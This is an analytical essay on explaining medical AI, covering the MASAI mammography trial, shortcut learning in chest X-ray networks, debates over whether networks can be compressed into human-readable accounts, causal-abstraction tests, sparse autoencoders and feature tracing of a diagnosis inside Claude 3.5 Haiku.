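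The trial's results don't show what produced a particular score. Transpara put 655 women in its extra-high-risk group, and radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them, or about 255, although their instructions favoured recall. They evidently thought most of its strongest warnings were false alarms. The trial measured how well radiologists and software did together, on average, across tens of thousands of women. A doctor can use the results to estimate roughly how often a score of 10 matters, but not to determine whether a particular woman's score came from a tumour or from some oddity of the image.

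MASAI also didn't test predictions without explanations. The marks showed radiologists where to look, which is a limited explanation, and every radiologist reading with AI had them for the higher scores. Nobody knows how the radiologists would have done with the scores alone, or with a fuller explanation of each score.

The radiologists' experience with the system may have mattered too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 in the first 80,033 women, a difference of about 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the difference rose to 29% because radiologists became used to the system and trusted it more, but the rise could also have been due to chance.

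### Do the results carry over to other hospitals?

Grote objects that London's comparison with drugs fails when a hospital wants to rely on results from elsewhere. If a drug trial includes enough people from all the relevant groups, doctors often assume that the drug will have a similar effect on their own patients. Grote says a network can fail even at another hospital in the same city, because that hospital uses different cameras, has a different mix of patients or labels its data differently. He cites a network for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

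Breast screening offers some evidence for both sides. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that detection with AI support rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings in Denmark and from 5.7 to 6.7 in Germany. Those studies weren't randomised, but MASAI also found an increase. The effect on recalls is less consistent. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, an analysis of six studies, recalls fell by 20% in the Danish programme, rose by 13% in a Spanish one and barely changed in Germany. The analysis attributes these differences to where each programme set its threshold and how it settled disagreements, not to the algorithm.

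If that is correct, a hospital can't expect MASAI's results just by buying the same software. It would also have to copy the Swedish arrangements, and its radiologists would have to respond to the scores in a similar way. Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was also limited to one maker's mammography machines, one AI system, and a country that recalls few women to begin with. They tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara. If the company has retrained its network since then, the trial is only indirect evidence about the new version. A drug such as aspirin doesn't have this problem, because its molecule stays the same.

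Grote somewhat overdraws the contrast. He acknowledges that philosophers dispute how far the results of drug trials generalize, and London himself wants tests in several places and continued checks. But there does seem to be a real difference. Human bodies are alike in many ways that matter to a drug, and doctors know some of the exceptions, such as kidney disease. A network can respond to anything in an image, including things its developers never thought of as inputs. Without some idea of what the network responds to, it is hard to know which changes at a hospital require a new test.

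### Two shortcuts in chest X-rays, and a newer case

Networks that read chest X-rays provided two well-known examples of this problem. Researchers measured the networks' accuracy by the *AUC*, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

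Testing elsewhere revealed the fall, but explaining it took further experiments. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have had an AUC of 0.86. The researchers showed that a network could tell the two hospitals' images apart more than 99.9% of the time, and heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray. When the researchers resampled the training data so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the original hospitals' images. These findings make the invented network's marker plausible.

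Early in the pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, often with positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested networks of this kind. The AUC fell from about 0.99 on images from the original sources to below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. They also examined the networks using heatmaps and software that altered an X-ray until the network classified it as positive or negative. According to Grote's summary of the findings, many of the networks relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

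In a newer study, *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose AI models on medical questions about images. When the researchers removed the images, leading models often still answered correctly, apparently because they could rely on the wording of the question or on what they had learned in training. The warning sign in this case was that accuracy fell too little. The researchers found it by changing the input, without testing at another hospital or looking inside the models, but they first had to suspect that the models might not be using the images.

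### Could outside testing replace explanation?

A hospital considering a network can learn a good deal by testing it on local patients. Indiana University didn't have to know about metal tokens to see that the pneumonia network was less accurate on its patients, and the lower accuracy would have been reason enough not to buy it. For this kind of decision, London seems right that results matter more than an explanation. The history of radical mastectomy is also a good reason not to accept a network just because its explanation sounds medically sensible.

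Testing works less well when the shortcut is also present at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues warned that a network may rely on a shortcut without losing accuracy elsewhere. Suppose all of a region's cancer centres put the same marker on their images and none of its screening clinics do. The two-neuron network could do well in tests throughout the region. If a clinic then took over a cancer centre's old scanner, which still added the marker, the network would start rating healthy patients with faint, smooth spots as probably having cancer. The earlier tests would not have revealed this problem, but anyone who knew what B detects could have predicted it.

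Even very large trials include few patients with any given rare feature. Suppose an uncommon type of implant made Transpara unreliable, and 1% of the women in MASAI had one. About 530 of them would have been in the AI group, and at the trial's overall rate only about four of those would have had cancer. If the software had misled radiologists about two of the four, nobody could have distinguished that from bad luck. A larger trial would help, but researchers would still have to guess which groups to examine separately.

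DeGrave and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use such networks until someone has examined what they rely on. A developer or an independent auditor could do this before the network is used on patients, so the conclusion doesn't imply that every doctor must receive an explanation of every score. But the examiner would need an account of the network that is short and clear enough for a person to notice that it relies on a metal token.

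## Whether a full causal account can be made short enough for a person to follow

Anyone who checks a network for something like a metal token needs an account that a person can read to the end. People often call networks understandable "in principle", because an engineer with the files can inspect every part of them. But the phrase can mean three different things:

- A network is *calculable* if someone can work out every step from the input to the output.
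- It is *compressible* if a much shorter account exists that is still faithful to how the network computes.
- It is *graspable* if some person, given time and good tools, could understand an account of it well enough to answer new questions.

Having a network's weights guarantees only that its output can be calculated. The density network has about 11 million weights, and reading one per second without stopping would take about 127 days. The reader would still not know the calculation for any mammogram, which has far more steps because the convolution layers reuse their weights across the image.

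A calculable thing need not be compressible. Anyone can read out a list of a million coin tosses, but there are too few short descriptions to go round, so almost every such list has no description much shorter than itself. Even a saving of ten tosses is possible for fewer than one list in 500. A compressible thing need not be graspable either. A zip file holds the same information as the original in less space, but, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, it isn't obviously any easier to understand. (The explanations that ARC wants to write for computers need not be graspable, or even short.)

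The amount a person can follow does not increase as networks grow. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, concludes that explanations of larger networks must leave out more and more, and adds that the training data can also be too large to inspect. Fifty people spending 30 seconds on each image would need nearly 300 working days to look through ImageNet, a research dataset of 14 million labelled images. The density network's training set is much smaller. At the same pace, one person could look through its 41,479 mammograms in about 43 working days, and might well notice a marker.

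### The optimists' argument

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a network that generalises, meaning that it does well on cases it wasn't trained on, must be compressible to some extent. They define structure as compressibility. The position of an ideal pendulum has structure, for example, because an equation and a starting point can replace a long list of measurements. The world has many such regularities, and training data contain them. A network can memorise randomised data, which have no regularities, but it can't generalise from them. So if a network generalises, they argue, it has learned some of the world's structure, and a good explanation would show that structure.

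There is some evidence that a short account might be possible. Some networks apparently just memorise their training data for a long time, then suddenly begin to generalise, which researchers call *grokking*. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network typically becomes internally simpler when this happens, as measured by, for example, the length of its shortest description.

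Researchers have also found short accounts of particular skills. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that judged depth from pairs of images, one for each eye, which required matching points that belonged to the same object. Researchers traced the network's connections and found that it worked mainly by suppressing wrong matches rather than detecting right ones. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reported that Llama, a large language model made by Meta, uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as months. These examples show that trained networks are not always inscrutable, but each covers only one skill, and a mammogram network may not use a method that is so simple to describe.

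The argument from generalisation also doesn't show how much shorter an account could be. Compressing the density network to a tenth of its size would still leave 1.1 million numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks may have memorised some answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

They propose a *principle of explanatory optimism* to get from an account that can be compressed to one that people can grasp. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligences, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. They compare this to the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can do whatever another can if it has enough time and memory. Similarly, people with enough time, memory aids and good explanations might be able to understand any intelligence in the class.

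They offer both forms as conjectures and say they give no arguments for them. They also leave it to others to define the class of intelligences, and a careless definition could make the principle empty. If the class contained only intelligences that people can understand, the principle would be true of them, but we could conclude nothing from it about the density network. Still, they think mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak form, and that a convincing case against the weak form should make researchers consider working on something else.

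The weak form might not be enough for medicine. Suppose one image in fifty carries the hospital's marker. An account of the two-neuron network that leaves out neuron B would then be exactly right for 98% of patients, because B is always 0 without the marker. The account would explain most of the network's behaviour but miss the shortcut, which affects only the other 2%.

### The pessimists' argument

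Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand this code. Training then produces millions of weights. People can inspect all of the trained network, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how it works.

Lillicrap and Kording explain this by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. People have long written instructional books about it, but any short list of rules leaves out others that make a large difference to how well someone plays. Lillicrap and Kording think recognising ordinary objects is more like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from any general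 rule. For instance, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children or clowns often hold them. A network that recognises balloons has to store facts like these.

Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters. A person reading one parameter per second could finish in about 28 hours, but Lillicrap and Kording stress that nobody would understand the compressed network.

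This seems a strong argument that no one could use a short account in place of the network and get equally accurate answers, but a doctor rarely needs to do that. "The marker adds between 1.2 and 2.7 points to the score" is true of the two-neuron network and gives her the information she most needs, although nobody could grade a scan with it. The strength of the argument also depends on the task. Grading breast density takes less knowledge of the world than recognising a thousand kinds of object, so it probably falls somewhere between tic-tac-toe and Go. But the density network learned from twelve radiologists, whose individual habits may not follow any rule.

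Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether a short account is possible. They say that it may be, that someone may prove it isn't, or that only a superhuman intelligence will manage it. Meanwhile, they recommend studying how networks learn.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more dismissive in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They point out that the weights of an advanced AI model take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times less. If such a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model itself could presumably have been far smaller. The gap is smaller for the density network, whose weights take up about 44 megabytes at four bytes each, or 44,000 times as much as a one-kilobyte paragraph.

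Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise the field's record. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those neurons did worse, so the explanation was at best partial. In March 2025, DeepMind gave lower priority to *sparse autoencoders*, which try to separate a network's activations into features that people can recognise, because results had been disappointing. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study broad patterns of activity, much as meteorologists study the weather without tracking molecules.

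That record is good evidence that short accounts take a lot of work to find, but weaker evidence that none exist. The broad patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott want to study would themselves be fairly short accounts.

Their best point is that compression tends to lose rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a strong reason not to trust a summary of a whole network, but a weaker objection to a short account of one rare case, such as "B detects the marker", though someone must first know to look for that case.

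### How hard is it to find the relevant part?

Researchers often begin by looking for a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces a certain behaviour by itself. The obvious method is to switch off every combination of neurons and see what happens. The two-neuron network has only four combinations, including the one with both neurons left on. Each extra neuron doubles the number, and with 300 neurons there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe.

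Cleverer methods can avoid much of this work, but perhaps not always. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on neuroscience and machine learning, reports that fully understanding a network's circuits requires, in the worst case, a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and that settling for an approximate understanding doesn't remove the problem.

"In the worst case" refers to the hardest networks that could exist, and the ones that hospitals use may be much easier. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that estimates circuits statistically. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the network that it examines, so doubling that number makes it take about four times as long. Someone still has to test whether the estimated circuit is right. *Formal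 Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is instead about discovering circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

The worst-case results therefore rule out a quick method that is certain to work on every network. A short account of the density network may still exist, and an engineer might find it by luck. But the results also mean that a network could have a shorter account that no one is ever able to find.

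### Concepts that people lack

A short account might also use concepts that nobody has. An auditor can understand "neuron B detects the hospital's marker" because they know what a marker is, but a network might rely on a pattern in breast tissue that radiologists have never noticed.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish concepts that people lack, but could learn with some effort, from *alien concepts*, which nobody could translate into human terms. If a network depends heavily on alien concepts, people could not understand even a very short account of it.

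Chess offers a way to study this, because chess programs have been better than people for decades. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with no human games in its training data. Encouragingly, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that the network's activations nevertheless encode many concepts that human players use.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. They treated a concept as a weighted combination of neurons. To find candidates, they compared the move sequence AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior sequences it had also considered. They searched for combinations of as few neurons as possible that were consistently more active, or consistently less active, along the preferred sequence.

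They then discarded the 97.6% of candidates that an earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn from example positions. They also dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not account for these concepts consistently better than human games did, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

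| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop. The advanced pawn weakens the opponent's king, which makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. The grandmaster who tried this puzzle had moved the bishop straight to the square it retreats to, and called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the solution.

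Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The thirteen changes are whole numbers that add up to eleven puzzles, with eight rises and two falls, so their standard error must be at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice that, so it probably wasn't just luck with the puzzles. But the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, and no comparison group practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions.

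The experiment is good evidence that people can sometimes learn a concept they lack from a machine. It doesn't show how many alien concepts AlphaZero has, because the researchers tested only concepts they had already selected as teachable to another AI. The grandmasters also seem to have learned a skill more than an explanation. Schut and colleagues write that it may not be clear to a person exactly what the example puzzles for one concept have in common.

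*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that doctors could similarly learn from a system that diagnoses cancer better than they do. That seems possible but riskier. A chess player who learns a bad idea from a machine soon starts losing games, but a radiologist who learns to see danger in faint, smooth spots because her practice images carried a marker might not discover the mistake for years.

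### Testing whether a short account is faithful

If someone produces a short account, an auditor needs to check that it is faithful to the network and doesn't merely give similar answers. The usual standard is *causal abstraction*, which treats the account as a simpler model and requires a way to translate the network's activations into that model's terms. The simpler model passes if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the simpler model.

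Suppose someone proposes a simple model of the two-neuron network. It classifies the spot as either bright and irregular or faint and smooth, checks whether the marker is present, and looks up the prediction. For a bright, irregular spot, the prediction is 0.82 with the marker and 0.50 without it. For a faint, smooth spot, it is 0.60 with the marker and 0.12 without it.

In the translation, B is above 0 if the marker is present and 0 if it is absent. The simple model is correct on all four of these images.

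To test the simple model, an engineer takes the bright, irregular spot without the marker and changes B from 0 to 0.8, its value for the faint, smooth spot with the marker. The network's probability rises to 0.92. The matching intervention in the simple model changes "marker absent" to "marker present", which gives 0.82. The results differ, so the simple model fails the test.

It fails because B detects the marker, but its activation also falls as the spot gets brighter, so a value of B taken from an image with a faint spot is too high for an image with a bright one. Comparing the outputs for the four images would not have shown this. Researchers make many such swaps and report how often the two results agree, a measure called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

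An account can pass the test without being useful. Any network passes as an account of itself, but that account is no shorter than the network. At the other extreme, *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) notes that a model that goes straight from input to output also counts as a causal abstraction, although it leaves out everything in between. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. It also criticizes the standard as all-or-nothing, which makes it hard to apply to accounts that are only partly right, as most short ones will be.

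### Too many explanations

Ideally, only one account of a given kind would pass such tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could try nearly every possibility. Their main example has two inputs, six neurons in its hidden layers and one output. It computes XOR, which is true if exactly one input is true.

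A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true, but not both. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. These methods always give the same answer, but they go through different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which one the network uses.

The researchers found more than one answer. In the network, 85 circuits each computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. When the researchers instead started from two candidate methods and looked for matching places in the network, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method.

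The problem was worse in larger networks. Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large ones may behave differently. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) also notes that researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on how they analyse it.

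With ARC's tiny *AlgZoo* networks, the difficulty is finding a full explanation at all, whereas the XOR network has many short explanations and the difficulty is choosing between them. According to Méloux and colleagues, picking the simplest doesn't settle the choice, because an explanation with one more neuron than its rival may well be the right one.

Their results mean that passing the tests doesn't show that an account describes how the network works. Whether that matters depends on what the account is for. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities, and this causes no trouble because both make the same predictions. If the marker raises the score in every account that passes the tests for a medical network, a doctor doesn't need to know which account is right, but an engineer who wants to repair the network by altering a few neurons does,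 because the accounts differ on which neurons to alter.

### When the translation does the work

Causal abstraction also depends on how complex a translation is allowed between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be counted as implementing any algorithm if there is no limit on the translation's complexity.

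If a network's activations are different for every input, a sufficiently elaborate translation can recover the input from them. The translation can then carry out the steps of any algorithm itself, making it look as though the network carried them out.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. In their task, a language model has to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Ben left the office, Ben sent a message to", where the right answer is "Anna". Untrained language models with random weights could not do the task at all, yet with a flexible enough translation they scored 100% on interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that solves it.

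More encouragingly, a perfect score required progressively less complicated translations as training went on. This suggests that training does put something like the algorithm into the network, and that the complexity of the translation is evidence of whether the algorithm is there. But nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow. Most researchers permit only linear translations, which add up activations with fixed weights, but there is growing evidence that networks store some information in ways that these would miss. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a strict limit may hide real features, while having no limit makes the test meaningless.

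*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that translations can still pick out spurious features even when they are strictly limited to linear ones. In its example, a language model tracks whether a word is singular or plural, and also has an extra neuron that plays no causal role. A linear translation can combine this neuron with the activations that carry the information and treat the mixture as one feature. An engineer who trusted that translation would think the extra neuron played a causal role.

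A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers also report which translations they allowed and whether an untrained network scores just as well. Intervening on the image avoids much of this difficulty, because people know what it means to remove a marker from the corner of a scan. If the predicted probability of cancer then falls, the marker affected the prediction, whichever account of the network's internals is right. That is enough reason for a hospital to stop using the network, but an engineer would need to know more to decide which neurons to change.

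## What researchers have found inside networks that handle medical cases

Removing a marker from an image shows whether it affects the network's prediction, but researchers have to think of testing that marker first. Kästner and Crook hope that studying the insides of networks will reveal faults nobody has thought to test for. They want researchers to treat a trained network more like an organism than a machine with a blueprint, and to borrow methods from the life sciences. Researchers would look for recurring patterns, divide the network into parts with different functions, locate each function, and alter those parts to see what happens.

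One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text from the internet. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. They say that no one could have predicted this from ordinary reliability tests, and that a heatmap highlighting the label would not explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. But researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict that written words will make CLIP misclassify other objects too.

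Kästner and Crook accept that such research takes more time and labour than running explanation software on one output. But they expect it to let engineers predict how a network will behave in unfamiliar conditions and correct faults by changing only the parts responsible. Both depend on finding parts that people can understand.

### Why neurons are the wrong parts

Neuron B in the two-neuron network was easy to explain because it detected only the hospital's marker. Neurons in real networks often respond to more than one thing. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) studies ResNet-50, which classifies everyday images and is a larger relative of the breast-density network. One of its neurons responds strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. An engineer who looked only at the images that activate it most would call it a snow detector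 and would not expect it to respond to a dog.

Many labelling methods look only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly. To find out how much this misses, Oikarinen and Weng switched off each neuron in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on each image in a test set. They then calculated how much of the neuron's total effect came from those strongly activating images.

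| Images that activate the neuron most | Average share of its effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 images (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 images (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

One popular method labelled each neuron using the 15 images that activated it most, and another used the top 100, so their labels described a very small part of what each neuron did. Oikarinen and Weng instead described a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, such as one that begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. This is more accurate, but a doctor would find a long list of such sums hard to use.

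Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give a likely reason for the untidiness. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't give each concept its own neuron. Researchers call this *superposition*.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates the meanings

Suppose a larger invented network uses two neurons, C and D, to represent three things: an irregular edge, the hospital's marker, and specks of calcium, which can be an early sign of breast cancer. An irregular edge activates C and the marker activates D. Calcium specks activate both, C at 0.6 and D at 0.8. If an engineer tells the doctor only that D was active, she won't know whether the network detected calcium specks or the marker.

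The usual remedy is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that rewrites activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One half, the encoder, turns activations into features. The other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the features. For C and D, the following formulas would do:

- Edge = max(0, C − 0.75 × D)
- Marker = max(0, D − 4/3 × C)
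- Specks = max(0, 2.5 × C + 2.5 × D − 2.5)
- Rebuilt C = Edge + 0.6 × Specks
- Rebuilt D = Marker + 0.8 × Specks

Nobody writes these formulas by hand. A computer adjusts them over many images to make the following quantity, the *loss*, as small as possible on average:

Loss = (C − rebuilt C)² + (D − rebuilt D)² + λ × (Edge + Marker + Specks)

The squared terms penalise inaccurate reconstruction. The last term penalises the total activation of the features, which encourages the autoencoder to use few features. λ sets the strength of this penalty. *SCALE* (2026) describes the same objective for tissue images, with 1,536 activations rewritten as 12,288 features. Some newer autoencoders instead keep the strongest features and set the rest to zero.

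When C is 0.6 and D is 0.8, either Specks alone at 1.0 or Edge at 0.6 together with Marker at 0.8 would rebuild both values perfectly. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.10 for Specks and 0.14 for Edge and Marker, so training favours Specks.

| What the image shows | C | D | Edge | Marker | Specks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular edge | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marker | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Calcium specks | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
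| Faint calcium specks | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly irregular edge and partly hidden marker | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The autoencoder gets the first three images right. It misses the faint specks and reports specks in the last image, which has none. Nobody who looks only at C and D could avoid the last mistake, because C and D have the same activations as they do for real specks. Preferring fewer features is sensible if edges and markers rarely occur together, but they might occur together very often at a hospital that puts its marker on every image.

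### What a name and a test can establish

A trained autoencoder produces numbered features without names. People can name a feature by looking at images in which it is active, or a language model can propose a name. Researchers can also check whether the feature tends to be active where something known, such as a certain kind of cell, is present. None of these methods shows that the feature affects the network's output.

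Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about networks by the evidence they need, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- *Association*: the Specks feature tends to be active in images with high cancer scores.
- *Intervention*: setting Specks to zero lowers the scores of the images tested.
- *Counterfactual*: this patient's score would have been lower without Specks.

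Joshi and colleagues classify what sparse autoencoders and automatically written feature names show as association, which doesn't establish causation. A good name predicts when a feature will be active, but the feature may still have no effect on the network's output. Switching features off provides causal evidence, though only for the inputs and interventions that researchers tried.

They think counterfactual claims are mostly impossible to verify without carefully controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for simple questions about one output. Although nobody can observe how a patient's life would have gone without smoking, an engineer can rerun her scan with Specks set to zero and read the new score. Establishing that Specks means calcium specks and nothing else is harder, and the last row of the table shows how that interpretation could be wrong.

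### A diagnosis inside a language model

Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a more elaborate relative of the sparse autoencoder to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one experiment, the model had to help with a diagnosis.

The researchers gave the model the case of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and tests showed slightly raised liver enzymes. The researchers asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria, which is protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure.

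The question never mentioned preeclampsia. Even so, features that are normally active in text about preeclampsia were active inside the model before it answered. The researchers traced how groups of features influenced one another:

1. Features for the woman's pregnancy and symptoms activated the preeclampsia features. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure, while the pain, headache and liver results contributed less.
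2. The preeclampsia features activated features for other signs of the condition, including visual problems and proteinuria.
3. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which could also explain the pain, were active at the same time.

To test this account, the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for signs of preeclampsia then became inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features helped cause the original answer. The researchers had named and grouped the features before measuring the effects, and the new answer fits the rival diagnosis they had already found in the model.

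A doctor can do much more with this account than with "neuron B was active." She can agree that high blood pressure in a pregnant woman points to preeclampsia and ask whether the liver results should have counted for more. She could also predict that the answer would probably change if the patient weren't pregnant.

However, the account leaves out a great deal. The features belong to a *replacement model*, which approximates parts of Claude using 30 million features. Wherever its activations differ from Claude's, the researchers add a correction that they can't interpret. They also take as given the part of the model that moves information from one word to another. They then discard the less important connections and group the remaining features by hand.

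Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Suppression can also be drastic. In the paper's introductory example, it means pushing features below zero, to a negative multiple of their original activation. In some other experiments, the researchers had to push features far beyond their usual activation to change the output, which suggested to them that they had found only part of the mechanism.

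The preeclampsia case was also a textbook one. The paper traces features for three more patients but reports no suppression tests for them. In two of these cases, the features form a fairly sensible path. One path runs from a sudden headache through bleeding around the brain to a question about neck stiffness, and the other runs from a stiff neck through meningitis to a question about a rash. The third patient is a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain and then wrote a confident list of reasons. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood to the heart, contributed to this answer, but the man's listed symptoms barely activated them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had really compared that diagnosis with heart failure. A doctor who read only the model's written reasons would not have noticed any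 difference between this case and the preeclampsia case.

### Mammograms, chest X-rays and tissue slides

Medical images are a harder test, because a feature of an image has no words to describe it. Three studies looked for features and changed them: *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) in mammograms; *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) in chest X-rays; and *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) in prostate tissue.

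| | Nakka | Bouzid and colleagues | Zafeiriou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Mammo-CLIP, trained on mammograms and their reports | MAIRA-2, which drafts chest X-ray reports | A grading network that reads features from UNI2-h, a general network for tissue images |
| Main data | About 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients | 158,555 training cases | 5,060 biopsy slides and 1,015 small tissue samples |
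| Features | 16,384 | 16,384 | 2,048 |
| Features with useful names | None named by experts | 288 (1.8%), named by a language model | 69 (3.4%), matched to pathologists' outlines |
| Effect of interventions | Removing more than 10 features sharply reduced accuracy | Mixed | 49% to 98% fewer predictions of the matching kind |

In the mammogram study, Nakka ranked features by their average activation in images with and without a suspicious finding. Keeping only the top ten for each group often recovered nearly all of the network's original accuracy. This shows that the relevant information is concentrated in a few features, but not that a radiologist would recognise them. Removing the top features harmed the network's performance, but Nakka reports no comparison with removing equally active features at random, so some of the harm could reflect how active the top features were.

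He judged the features by whether they were active inside the areas that annotators had marked. For suspicious calcium deposits, 7 of the top 10 features appeared to be, but he describes the match for masses as weak. His own measurements suggest that masses were the better match. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the features and the marked areas averages about 0.11 for calcium deposits and 0.17 for masses. Both averages are low, so it would be generous to say that most of these features detect masses or calcium deposits.

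One of Nakka's features stays active in the image background whether or not there is a suspicious finding. He concludes that the network partly relies on it. That reliance could be a fault, but the claim rests on association, because he removed features in groups and never tested this one alone. A feature equally active in every mammogram would add the same amount to every score and would not change which patients ranked highest.

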